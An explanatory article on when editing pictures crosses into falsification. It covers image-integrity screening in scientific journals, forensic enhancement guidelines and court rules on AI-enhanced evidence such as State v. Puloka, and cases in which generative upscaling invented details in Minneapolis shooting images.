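World Press Photo would exclude a photograph if an object had been removed from it in any of these ways. The journals can be more flexible because, according to the working group, they aim to work with authors, not police them. An editor can print the corrected figure, and the paper can still be useful.

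### How common are altered figures?

The best-known estimate comes from Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*. They examined by eye 20,621 papers that contained the term "Western blot" and had appeared in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. In 782 of these papers, or 3.8%, they found images that had been used more than once and presented as different experiments.

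About 29% of those papers had simple duplicates, which can easily result from inserting the wrong file. In another 46%, someone had shifted, rotated or flipped the repeated image, and in 25% someone had altered it, for example by copying individual bands. Bik and colleagues thought misconduct was somewhat more likely in the last two groups, because such changes take deliberate effort, but they could not determine what any author intended.

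The 3.8% does not measure how often scientists retouch figures, because Bik and colleagues did not count backgrounds patched to remove a smudge, or unmarked joins between lanes. Journals that check for a wider range of problems before publication find many more, according to *Image Integrity in Research Publication* (Christopher, 2020). In a 2017 trial at the journal eLife, 18 of 100 manuscripts had duplications, 7 had too much contrast and 6 had signs of manipulation such as erasing or cloning. The Journal of Cell Biology and EMBO Press had authors amend figures in about 20% of the manuscripts they checked, and rejected about 1% over serious problems such as fabrication. Most of the breaches that editors find can therefore be fixed by replacing a figure.

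Screening probably keeps some bad figures out of print. In the 2016 study, 0.3% of the Journal of Cell Biology's papers had inappropriate duplications, compared with 12.4% of the International Journal of Oncology's. This doesn't prove that screening caused the difference, because authors with doubtful figures may choose journals that don't check. Journals with higher citation rates also tended to have fewer problems.

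Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, found a much higher rate in one specialised field. They had planned to review treatments for brain injury after bleeding around the brain. Hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals, but none had worked in patients, so they investigated the papers instead. They ran all 608 papers through Imagetwin, a program that searches for repeated images, and inspected blots from 80 of them by eye. They judged 243 papers, or 40%, to be problematic, nearly all because of their images. In 133 papers, a figure overlapped with one in a different article.

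The team looked closely at this field because its results were already implausible, so this rate should not be applied to biology as a whole. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 papers, retracted 19 and attached a warning to another 12. About two-thirds had no notice to readers. Nine of the corrected papers still had problems.

### What software finds, and what it misses

Journals increasingly use software for the first check. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) lists images among the things publishers screen when a paper arrives. In his 2021 comments on the STM draft, Rossner argued that journals are obliged to screen every image in every paper they accept. He called the issue "contentious" and criticised the draft for not explaining how to do this screening.

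Programs are good at finding repeated images, even if someone has rotated, flipped or stretched them. They can also search far more pictures than a person could remember. Imagetwin compares each figure with a database that held about 75 million scientific images when Aquarius and colleagues used it. It can miss a copy if the other image is not in the database, so the company separately compared all 608 papers with one another.

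Jana Christopher, who checks figures for the publisher FEBS Press, told editors that automated tools were worse at finding manipulation than duplication, Science Editor reported. She raises the contrast in Photoshop and looks for odd cuts and edges. Some programs analyse the fine random variation, or noise, in an image's background, because a pasted area often has a different noise pattern from its surroundings. A person then has to decide whether an anomaly matters, since a program may flag a legitimate reuse of the same control image. No program can detect from a published figure alone that the authors mislabelled a sample.

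Generated pictures weaken the most reliable of these checks, because if a model generates a new blot, the software may have no earlier image to match. Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated studies, have already used AI-generated figures, according to *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, the American Society for Microbiology's explanation of why it adopted the program.

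### AI-generated and AI-altered figures

Most leading journals restrict generated images or require authors to disclose them. AMED compared their rules as they stood in January 2025.

| Journal | Rule on AI-generated images |
|---|---|
| Nature and its sister journals | Banned, with labelled exceptions for art from contracted agencies, images in papers about AI, and tools built on specific scientific data that others can verify |
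| Science | Banned unless the editors give explicit permission |
| JAMA | Discouraged unless part of the research design or methods; authors must describe the content and name the tool, version and maker |
| The Lancet | Mainly for brainstorming and suggesting ideas for images |
| The EMBO Journal | Mainly for improving the style, accessibility or quality of work that people made; authors must label AI-generated data |
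| NEJM, the BMJ and the Journal of Cell Biology | Authors must disclose which tool they used and how |

These rules mostly cover pictures that a model made. They give less guidance on real micrographs that a model has altered, which the older rule covers reasonably well. A generative editor asked to clean up the background of a blot also redraws the bands, so it may break the older rule by adding or removing a feature. Even the small changes from compressing the picture matter, because a faint band may differ only slightly from its background. Disclosing the tool would tell readers that a model redrew the figure, but they would still need the source data to know what the experiment showed.

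### When nobody can prove intent

Editors can rarely prove what an author meant to do. A patch of copied background might come from vanity, ignorance of the rules or fraud. This is a serious problem for a scheme whose top level requires evidence of intent, but editors can usually avoid judging intent by checking whether the source data support the figure.

The Journal of Cell Biology has taken this approach for years. It withdraws its acceptance of a paper if four editors agree that manipulation has called the conclusions into question, and it does not investigate intent, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *Focus on*. Under COPE's flowchart for published papers, editors can also act without finding anyone guilty. If someone has obviously edited part of an image in a way that affects the conclusions, the editor should retract the paper, or consider a correction if the change is very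 minor and most of the results still hold.

One such case involved a paper on how bacteria respond to antibiotics. The corresponding author's institution had a faculty member compare the figures with the original laboratory records. The reviewer found serious errors in how the authors had assembled the figures, but no evidence of deliberate misconduct, and judged that the data supported the paper's conclusions. The editors of PLOS Biology broadly agreed about the conclusions, but still published an *Expression of Concern* because there were so many image problems and the authors disputed some of the reviewer's findings. The journal thereby warned readers that the figures were unreliable without accusing anyone of fraud.

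Asking for source data can also clear people of suspicion. Aquarius and colleagues initially marked 250 papers as suspicious but dropped seven after hearing from authors or editors or looking more carefully.

The practice can harm honest authors. Bernd Pulverer of EMBO, a member of the STM working group, pointed out that editors can only correct or retract a paper, and said they need an option in between. Many scientists treat a retraction as a disgrace even when the cause was a mistake. An author who kept the original files for the five years Wiley requires and then deleted them would also have nothing to send if a reader questioned the figure after ten years. Some of the papers that Aquarius and colleagues flagged dated from 2008.

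Dishonest authors can fake the source data, as Christopher warned. One remedy comes from Cytiva, a laboratory equipment maker, which sells blot scanners that sign each image with an encrypted hash, a short code calculated from the file. Free software can then verify that the image is original. If an author erased a band from a signed image, the check would fail, but it would not detect that the author had put the wrong sample in the lane.

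## What may a forensic examiner change in a picture used as evidence?

Forensic examiners may change a picture much more than news photographers or scientists, as long as other people can trace the changes back to the original. Suppose a security camera in a dark car park records a car whose number plate is too dim to read. An examiner may brighten the picture to make the plate readable, even if the lamps and pale cars turn solid white. AP would not accept that in a news photograph, but a court can, because the judge and jury can also look at the original.

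The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) writes guidance for forensic laboratories in the United States. Under SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines*, any change made through processing is acceptable if the examiner:

- preserves the original and works only on a copy;
- documents the steps well enough for a comparably trained person to understand them and extract comparable information from the picture;
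- presents the result as a processed picture;
- follows the guidelines' other recommendations, most of which concern the risks of particular techniques.

A formal standard, ASTM's *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Processing* (2021), sets nearly the same conditions as SWGDE's guidelines. SWGDE still lists the 8 February 2016 version of its guidelines as current, so they predate image editors that follow typed instructions.

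### Rules about procedure

SWGDE's rules mostly limit how an examiner edits a picture, while news rules mostly limit what a photographer may change. For example, an examiner may filter out a repeating pattern, such as a window screen, to show more clearly what is behind it. World Press Photo would exclude a photograph for that, because the screen was part of the scene. An examiner may also sharpen a picture so strongly that it "may no longer be an accurate representation of the overall scene", if this helps to interpret small details. SWGDE also lets examiners lighten or darken a single area, which most leading journals forbid in a scientific figure.

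Keeping the original gives examiners the fixed starting point that Campbell found missing in news photography. SWGDE accepts that cameras process images heavily, but it treats the first recorded file as the original, and examiners document every change from there. If the true shades matter, a crime-scene photographer can include a test chart of known greys or colours in the scene, and an examiner can later adjust the picture until the chart looks right. World Press Photo's jury has no such chart when it decides whether a photographer has made a sky too dark.

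Rules about procedure alone would not be enough, because an examiner could preserve the original, paste a different number plate onto a copy, record every step and label the result as processed. SWGDE and ASTM both guard against this by telling examiners to avoid artifacts (features that the processing creates) that add misleading information. They also warn against losing detail if that could lead someone to misread the picture.

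### Enhancement, restoration and lost detail

SWGDE distinguishes enhancement, which is meant to improve how a picture looks, from restoration, which tries to undo a particular kind of damage, such as blur from a moving car. An examiner can sharpen a picture without knowing why it is blurry, but she needs a mathematical description of the damage to restore it.

Each technique carries its own risk.

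| Technique | What it does | Risk that SWGDE names |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Lightens or darkens the picture | Light areas lose detail if the picture is too bright, and dark areas if it is too dark |
| Gamma correction and curves | Change contrast within a chosen range of brightness | Lost detail, reversed colours, artifacts, or a false impression of the lighting |
| Sharpening | Raises the contrast of small details | Noise and existing artifacts become more visible |
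| Noise reduction | Lowers the contrast of small details to hide random specks | Relevant detail disappears too |
| Deblurring | Reverses a blur with a known cause | Noise, or a poor description of the blur, limits how much the examiner can recover |
| Perspective correction | Stretches the picture to undo a slanted view | Objects lose their natural appearance |

Sharpening and noise reduction have opposite effects on the same small details. A faint dot on the car-park plate might be a screw or a random speck. In both cases, sharpening makes the dot stand out and noise reduction hides it, so the examiner can't use either filter to find out which it was.

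Deblurring calculates the true pixel values from the blurred ones. Suppose a car moved sideways during the exposure, so that each recorded value is the average of two neighbouring true values. A row of the picture reads 0.3, then 0.5. If the examiner knows that the first true value was 0.2, the second must have been 0.4, because 0.2 and 0.4 average 0.3. By the same reasoning, the third was 0.6.

Now suppose noise led her to take the first value as 0.3. The second comes out as 0.3 and the third as 0.7. The error of 0.1 continues along the row, changing sign at each pixel and adding faint stripes that were never on the car. Practical filters are designed to reduce such errors, but they can't eliminate them.

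Some detail cannot be recovered. The same blur turns a row of fine stripes, alternating between 0.2 and 0.8, into an even grey of 0.5. A plain grey surface of 0.5 would give the same recording, so the recording alone cannot show which of the two was there. Under SWGDE's guidelines, totally lost information "cannot be replaced", whether it was lost to blur or hidden behind another object. Partial restoration still often works, and a partly readable plate may be enough to narrow down a list of cars.

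### A log for the car-park photograph

SWGDE's predecessor for imaging was the Scientific Working Group on Imaging Technology (SWGIT). Its *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement* says that accurate documentation is necessary to meet the legal requirements for using a picture in court, and that it lets other professionals understand the enhancement and produce comparable results. SWGDE lets the amount of detail depend on what the picture is for.

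For the car-park photograph, this time with a parked car and no blur, an examiner's log might look like this.

| Entry | What the examiner records |
|---|---|
| 1. Original | Copied carpark_0417.jpg from the camera's recorder; calculated its hash; stored it as read-only |
| 2. Working copy | Made a copy; confirmed that its hash matched; saved it as an uncompressed TIFF |
| 3. Crop | Kept columns 1,210 to 1,330 and rows 640 to 680 |
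| 4. Gamma correction | Applied γ = 0.5 to the whole crop; noted the software and its version |
| 5. Noise reduction | Tried a 3 × 3 median filter; rejected it because it shortened the strokes of the letters |
| 6. Enlargement | Enlarged the crop four times by repeating pixels |
| 7. Result | Saved the file under a new name; calculated its hash; labelled it "processed" |
| 8. Finding | Read the first four characters; could not tell whether the fifth was 8 or B; gave no opinion on the last two |
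| 9. Exhibit | Printed the full original and the processed crop side by side, with labels |

Changing even one pixel almost certainly changes the hash, so anyone can later check that the stored original is the file the examiner received. The examiner saves the working copy as a TIFF because a JPEG loses a little more information each time someone saves it. Converting the file to a TIFF doesn't undo the camera's JPEG compression. SWGDE warns that a TIFF may contain a previously compressed picture, which is one reason to record where the file came from.

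The gamma correction made most of the difference to legibility. The letters on the plate had a value of 0.04 and their background 0.09, so the plate looked almost uniformly black. The correction raised these values to 0.2 and 0.3, which doubled the difference between them. It also amplified the noise in the shadows, which is why she tried the median filter.

That filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in a square around it. The strokes of these letters are two pixels wide. At the end of a stroke, four of the nine pixels belong to the letter and five to the background, so the middle value is a background value and the filter erases the end. A letter could lose the short bar that distinguishes it from another.

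Recording the rejected filter is useful, even though another examiner could reproduce the exhibit without knowing about it. A defence lawyer may ask whether the original examiner kept trying settings until the plate matched the suspect's car. The log also shows that she stopped when she could get no more information from the picture. Under SWGDE's guidelines on image analysis, examiners should report any opinions they reach and also report when they cannot form one.

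A second examiner who has the original and the log can repeat the crop, gamma correction and enlargement and compare the results. A generative edit is harder to check this way. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* points out that the same AI tool can produce different results from the same video, depending on its random numbers. Fixing those numbers could make the result repeatable, but the tool might then invent the same false character every time. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) says some of these tools add "artificial pixel information" to pictures. Even if the log records that an examiner used such a tool, the added pixels aren't evidence of what was on the plate.

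### How courts use the original and the log

In US federal courts, the party offering a picture has to authenticate it by showing that it is what they say it is. They need only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to reach that conclusion, and a witness who was there can usually supply it. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations*, published in November 2025, lists cases in which courts accepted photographs based on metadata about how and when a device made them. Metadata can also raise doubts, as in the defamation case between the actors Johnny Depp and Amber Heard, where it showed that someone had imported an image into photo-editing software.

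Enhancement does not usually keep a picture out of court. In *United States v. Fisher* (2022), a federal court in Montana admitted enhanced stills as duplicates because they accurately reproduced the original. In *Commonwealth v. Auker* (1996), a Pennsylvania court approved a Chevrolet representative's use of enhanced images to identify a vehicle's make and model.

The court must also decide whether the examiner may give an expert opinion, such as her reading of the plate. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling her must show that, more likely than not, her methods are reliable and she applied them reliably. Judges often consider whether other scientists have tested and accepted the method and whether it has a known error rate. The log helps show what she did, but she would need other evidence, such as tests on plates with known numbers, to show how often she misreads an 8 as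 a B.

The opposing party can check the examiner's work only if it can get the files. SWGDE tells laboratories that the original, the processed picture and the documentation "may be discoverable", meaning the opposing party may be entitled to see them. The person who processed the picture normally testifies about it, but someone else with the right skills and knowledge may do so. The witness should expect questions about whether the software works as its maker describes, whether the process is repeatable and, for a restoration, whether the examiner modelled the damage accurately.

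In 2024, a Washington State judge excluded an AI-enhanced video partly because the tool used "opaque methods" (Dataconomy, 2024). Even with a careful log of the settings, no examiner could have explained the process step by step.

England and Wales regulate forensic laboratories as well as the evidence. Under the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, an official regulator issues a code of practice, which came into force in October 2023. For the activities it covers, the code requires laboratories to validate a method (test that it is fit for its purpose) before relying on it in casework. A court may take a breach of the code into account, but the Act does not automatically exclude the evidence. The regulator can also order a provider to stop work that puts the course of justice at substantial risk. SWGDE has no such power over American laboratories. An advantage of the English approach is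 that laboratories can find faults in a new sharpening tool before a defendant has to challenge them at trial.

### Proposed US rules on AI evidence

Two draft federal rules would address AI more directly, but neither was close to taking effect in late 2026. Proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A party offering such output without an expert would have to show that it met the reliability standards of Rule 702. The rule would seem to apply if a police officer typed "read this plate" into an AI tool and brought the answer to court.

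The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal courts, received more than 70 written comments on the proposal. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), the committee revised the text in May so that the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output. The committee then postponed publishing the new version so that technical experts could examine it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

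A working draft of Rule 901(c) concerns items fabricated wholly or partly with generative AI. To trigger an inquiry, a party would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the picture was fabricated, not just a claim that it is a deepfake. The side offering the picture would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. An eyewitness's testimony would not ordinarily be enough at that stage, because a good fake can fool witnesses.

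The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested listing signs that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, unexplained edits, gaps in the record of who held the file, and a party that offers a copy without the native file (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Someone with the car-park log could answer most of these objections, which would be much harder with only a brightened screenshot of the plate.

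The committee has held this draft back because courts have seen few such disputes. A survey of federal judges received 931 responses, and only fifteen judges reported that a litigant had challenged a picture or recording as a deepfake. Brinsa notes that the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. One judge reported a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording had led to an indictment. The government later dropped the charges, and nobody has established whether AI made the recording.

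Some scholars think the existing rules are mostly adequate. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School argues that they already require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable and let courts detect and deter forgeries, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). But he sees a gap when non-expert witnesses report an AI system's output. By autumn 2026, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rulemaking project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

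Bellin's confidence is easier to share when a court has more than the picture to go on. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to sort real from AI-generated media. For images, participants did no better than chance and were too ready to accept synthetic ones as genuine. Legal training made no difference, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). These results are a stronger reason to doubt a jury that has only the picture than a trial in which an expert has compared the picture with its original and the other side has questioned her.

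### When nobody can demand the original

SWGDE's conditions work best when a trained examiner recognises that a filter has gone too far, an opponent has a reason to check her work and a judge can exclude the result. But even in criminal cases, the opponent may not know there is anything to check. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that police may use AI tools to generate leads without mentioning the processing in their reports. If officers found a suspect through an AI-sharpened image of a number plate but the prosecutor never showed it to the jury, the defence might not think to ask for it.

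Access to the original can also be unequal. Brinsa argues that courts will increasingly rely on the record of how a file came to exist, and that this record usually belongs to someone. In the car-park case it may belong to the company that runs the cameras. A driver who thinks the examiner misread the plate would need the company's file, and probably his own expert to examine it.

None of these checks applies when someone posts the picture online. Suppose the car park's owner sharpens the plate with a phone app and shares it in a neighbourhood group, asking who drives the car. The app draws a clear 8 where the camera recorded a character that could equally have been a B. Neighbours may then accuse the wrong driver. They have no log in which to see that the character was doubtful, and they can't order the owner to produce the file.

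The original car park footage might never be copied from the recorder, and many recorders overwrite old footage after a few weeks. An editing app could automatically save the original and log the edits, but the owner could still post the sharpened image of the number plate without the original or the log.

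## When does making a picture clearer become making something up?

The car park's owner asked his phone app only for a clearer picture, and it drew a sharp 8 that gave the neighbours information about the car that was not in the recording. That makes the edit a substantive alteration, and possibly a false one, even though asking for a clearer picture sounds as cosmetic as asking for a brighter one.

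### What a small picture leaves out

A distant camera loses detail by averaging, as motion blur does. A patch of a scene that a close-up would record as a 2 by 2 block of pixels might fill only one pixel from farther away, and that pixel would hold the average of the four values. If that average is 100, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), all four values might have been 100, as on a plain grey wall. Or two might have been 0 and two 200, as at the edge of a black letter on a pale plate.

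If pixel values are whole numbers, 8,752,741 different four-pixel blocks average exactly 100. The file stores only that average, so both the original values and their arrangement are lost. For example, a block averaging 100 at the top left corner of the doubtful character could have had two pale pixels above two dark ones, from the flat top of a B, or dark pixels on a diagonal, from the curve of an 8.

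A letter or digit in a picture usually covers many pixels, which together often preserve enough of its shape for it to be legible. When they don't, enlarging the picture means choosing among different originals that would have produced the same file.

### How each method fills the gap

The usual methods of enlarging an image rest on different assumptions about the scene. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) describes the conventional methods, which forensic laboratories have used for decades.

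| Method | What fills the new pixels | What it assumes | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Copies of the closest recorded pixel | The scene was uniform across each recorded pixel | Jagged edges, so a round tyre looks like a stack of squares |
| Bilinear interpolation | Weighted averages of 4 recorded pixels | Brightness changed evenly between recorded pixels | Blur and faint halos along edges |
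| Bicubic interpolation | Weighted averages of 16 recorded pixels | Brightness changed along a smooth curve | Similar faults, usually milder |
| Generative upscaling | Content that fits patterns in the model's training pictures | The scene resembled the training pictures | Sharp, believable detail that was never there |

Doubling a picture's width and height with nearest neighbour interpolation turns a pixel with a value of 100 into four pixels of 100. Bilinear interpolation also uses the values of surrounding pixels. If the next pixel is 200, doubling the width puts a 125 and a 175 between the two original centres, which looks smoother but still adds no detail. SWGDE calls it a common misconception that enlarging a picture increases its detail.

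Repeating a pixel is also a guess, since few real surfaces are uniform. But people can see the blocks and know that the picture has no finer detail. SWGDE therefore suggests nearest neighbour for small objects, such as a weapon in someone's hands, where a smoother method could make it look as if the camera recorded more detail than it did.

Even conventional enlargement can be challenged in court. In the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, prosecutors tried to zoom in on a video by pinching an iPad's screen, but the judge would not allow it unless they could explain how the device filled in the new pixels.

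The Wikipedia article *Image scaling* describes generative upscaling as a search for a believable picture that would shrink back to the original. A sharp 8 and a sharp B might both shrink back to the same blurry character, so comparing the shrunken result with the original could not reveal a wrong choice. A tool that redraws the whole picture from a typed instruction may produce one that doesn't even shrink back to the original.

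Restored images that look more realistic can be less accurate. According to Criminal Legal News, Regev Cohen and colleagues proved in 2024 that a generative restoration becomes more uncertain as its output looks more realistic. A perfectly realistic restoration has at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem.

Average squared error, a simpler measure, shows how a doubling can arise. Suppose a lost pixel was equally likely to have been 0 or 200. A program that always fills in 100 is wrong by 100, so its average squared error is 10,000. A program that picks 0 or 200 at random, to reproduce the crisp edges of real letters, is right half the time and wrong by 200 the other half, so its average squared error is 20,000.

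Real models usually do better than a coin toss because they use the surroundings. If every plate in the state had a letter in fifth place, a model trained on such plates might correctly draw a B. A human examiner could reach the same conclusion, but she would say she had inferred it from the plate format. In the sharpened picture, the B would look as if the camera had recorded it.

### *State v. Puloka*

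The Washington judge who objected to a tool's "opaque methods" in 2024 was ruling on this kind of enlargement. The state had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, in 2021. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he argued that he had tried to calm a violent confrontation, then fired in self-defence, and had killed his opponent and two bystanders by accident. A witness had filmed about ten seconds of the incident on an iPhone and shared the clip on Snapchat. It was blurry, with blocky edges, and the defence wanted the jury to see a clearer version.

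Its expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, was a videographer and filmmaker who had worked with video since 1993. He enlarged the clip with Topaz Video AI and processed it further in Adobe Premiere Pro. World Press Photo bans Topaz's photo enlarger from its contest. Racherbaeumer testified that the tool he used to enlarge the clip added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. He acknowledged that he had no forensic training and did not know which videos the developers had trained the tool on or whether it used generative AI.

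The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst. About half of his 300 court appearances in the previous ten years had been for the defence, according to CasebriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*. He testified that the tool had increased the number of pixels roughly sixteenfold and changed the shapes and colours of objects.

He also said the tool had destroyed evidence about the recording itself. Compressed video stores some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames. An analyst could no longer tell which were which in the enhanced version.

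A sixteenfold increase in pixels, like the one in Puloka's clip, can be legitimate. The examiner in the car-park example made a frame four times as wide and four times as high, which gave 16 pixels for every recorded one, but all her new pixels were copies of recorded ones. In Puloka's clip, a model had produced most of what the jury would have seen, by a process that neither expert could explain or repeat.

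Washington courts apply the Frye test, named after a 1923 case. The side offering evidence from a new scientific technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. The defence argued that video producers accepted the tool. Fredericks replied that forensic analysts did not, because they care more about an image's integrity than its appearance.

On 29 March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough sided with the prosecution. He held that forensic video analysts were the relevant community, and that they had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* that the defence had cited no appellate decision or publication approving such evidence.

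McCullough also excluded the video because it did not meet the state's requirement that expert evidence be reliable and helpful, and because the risk of prejudice and confusion outweighed any value it had. He wrote that the video showed what the model "thinks" should be there. He expected "a muddling of eyewitness testimony", according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

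The jury saw the original clip instead and convicted Puloka in May 2024. The judge sentenced him to life without parole.

The ruling prevented a defendant facing life in prison from using a picture that he thought would help him. In *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested a compromise to KING 5 in which courts could treat such videos as visual aids, like reconstructions of how a car accident might have happened. But jurors might forget that much of an enhanced clip is guesswork, because it still looks like footage, whereas they can easily recognise an animated car as an illustration.

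### Rulings since *Puloka*

*Puloka* is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind other courts. Federal courts and most states have replaced the Frye test with a more flexible one, under which general acceptance is only one consideration. Another court might therefore admit video enhanced with a tool that forensic analysts had tested on clips with known contents, even though the *Puloka* court rejected video enhanced with Topaz. *Court excludes AI-enhanced videos from trial evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the decision but thought courts might eventually accept similar technology.

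As of late 2025, Criminal Legal News knew of no published US decision approving generatively enhanced video as trial evidence, but many trial rulings never appear in published opinions. Sandra Ristovska, who directs the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado, says lawyers are submitting AI-enhanced videos more often and some judges allow them (CU Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom*, 2025). She also worries that only some litigants can afford the technology.

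Two appellate courts ruled on AI and video in 2026, but neither had to decide whether an enlarged recording still counted as a recording. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court refused to exclude a video merely because it might have been a deepfake, since the defence had no evidence that anyone had manipulated it (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). In September, an Arizona appeals court ordered a new sentencing hearing for a man convicted of manslaughter because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video of the victim (Bontke, 2026, *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*).

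### Better-looking faces, worse matches

Police can also use an enhanced picture long before a trial, for example to search for a suspect. A facial recognition system compares a face with a database and returns a list of candidates, each with a similarity score. If the face comes from a poor security video, an investigator may be tempted to clean up the image before running the search.

A guidance document that NIST, the US standards institute, hosts on its website warns about this practice. In one example, a search using an unedited security-camera still of a man found his police photograph, though with a low score. After a generative tool enlarged and sharpened the still, his photograph no longer appeared in the results. The tool had changed the shape of his mouth and added detail and colour around his mouth and eyes.

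The opposite error, matching the wrong person, is more dangerous for other people in the database, because an invented feature may resemble one of theirs. NIST's document warns that processed faces can produce "high scoring imposters", meaning wrong people whose scores look convincing. The new face also depends on the tool's training pictures, so it may not reflect the person's age or racial features.

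The document gives examples but no error rates, and reports no known research on how widely investigators use these tools. It acknowledges that processing may sometimes bring up the right person. It therefore permits generative processing with "extreme caution", but requires anyone judging a possible match to compare the candidate with the original picture, not the generated one.

Comparing each match with the original image should catch many false matches, but not all. If the original was too blurred to search, it may also be too blurred to rule anyone out. An examiner who has already seen a sharp version of the face may find it hard to judge the blurred one without being influenced by it.

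### Minneapolis, January 2026

On 7 January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Witnesses' videos showed him wearing a mask. Within hours, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to "unmask" him, and a picture of a bare-faced man began to circulate. A blurred image of a face limits what the real face could look like, but an image of a masked face shows almost nothing about the mouth and chin, so Grok could only invent them.

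The picture spread together with the name Steve Grove. It is unclear where the name came from, and nobody has shown that the picture produced it, but the picture gave people a face to attach to the name. By the next morning, people were directing their anger at two men called Steve Grove who had nothing to do with the shooting, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*. One, a gun shop owner in Missouri, woke to find his Facebook page under attack. The other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. News organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, whose face did not match the generated one, as the newspaper reported in *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026).

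On 24 January, federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, in the same city. Someone used AI to sharpen a blurry frame from a witness's video, and the result showed a kneeling agent without a head. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared the image with the footage and found that the AI had turned the sole of a man's boot into something like a jagged rock or a block of dirty ice.

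The most important change was in Pretti's right hand. He had been holding a phone, but in the sharpened picture it resembled a handgun. The Department of Homeland Security had said that he approached officers with a pistol, and some people took the picture as proof. According to Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, a retired US general, Tony Thomas, posted it without a caption in reply to officials' statements. Pretti did own a gun, but authenticated footage showed an agent removing it from a holster on Pretti's belt. The invented gun in his hand could therefore make it seem that he had been threatening the agents when they shot him.

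People on the other side used the picture too. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. His office later told AFP that staff had not realised it had been "slightly edited" (*Misrepresent reality*, 2026). In the same speech, Durbin accused the Trump administration of telling Americans "don't believe your eyes" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin Responds To The Killing Of Alex Pretti On The Senate Floor*). His critics could answer that his own evidence was fake, although several genuine videos showed the killing. Someone held up the picture again at a House hearing on 10 February, according to the conservative outlet The Federalist (*Top Dem Uses Fabricated AI Photo Of ICE*, 2026).

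The news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, broadcast a different altered picture, a portrait of Pretti from the government department where he worked. The available copy was a photograph of a photograph, and somebody had used AI to improve it. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* reports that the AI version gave him broader shoulders, more tanned skin and a less pronounced nose, and garbled the embroidery on his shirt. The beautification resembles the unrequested smoothing that Ilyosbekov measured in commercial image editors.

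MS NOW said it had taken the picture from the internet without knowing it had been edited. Other outlets, including the Daily Mail, had used it too. The podcaster Joe Rogan nevertheless accused the channel of making Pretti handsome to win him more sympathy. The channel re-edited the segment and added an editor's note, according to Fox News. Misrepresenting Pretti's looks did less harm than inventing a gun, but it led people to mistake journalists' carelessness for propaganda.

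Generated detail can also make people doubt something true. In *AI Enhancement Isn't Assistance—It's Reconstruction, And That Changes Everything*, anlen and Cizek describe an enlarged still from a video deposition of Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Some people compared her face with older photographs and concluded that the woman was somebody else. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, attributed the differences to generated detail and lens distortion.

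### When a plausible guess is what people want

Many people want a clearer picture for reasons other than establishing a fact. A family may want to hang a copy of their only photograph of a great-grandmother, which has a white crack across her sleeve. Believable cloth over the crack serves them better than a faithful record of the damage. Film-makers have similar reasons to restore old home videos with faded colours and blurred faces. Refusing such requests because the new pixels are guesses would deprive people of something useful without protecting anyone.

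A person with poor eyesight may follow an old film more easily if software draws crisp outlines around the actors, even if it invents some of the buttons on their clothes. But if the same person photographs a medicine bottle to read the dose, software that enlarges the photo and turns an unreadable digit into a clear 5 could do serious harm. A blurred digit would at least prompt them to call the pharmacist.

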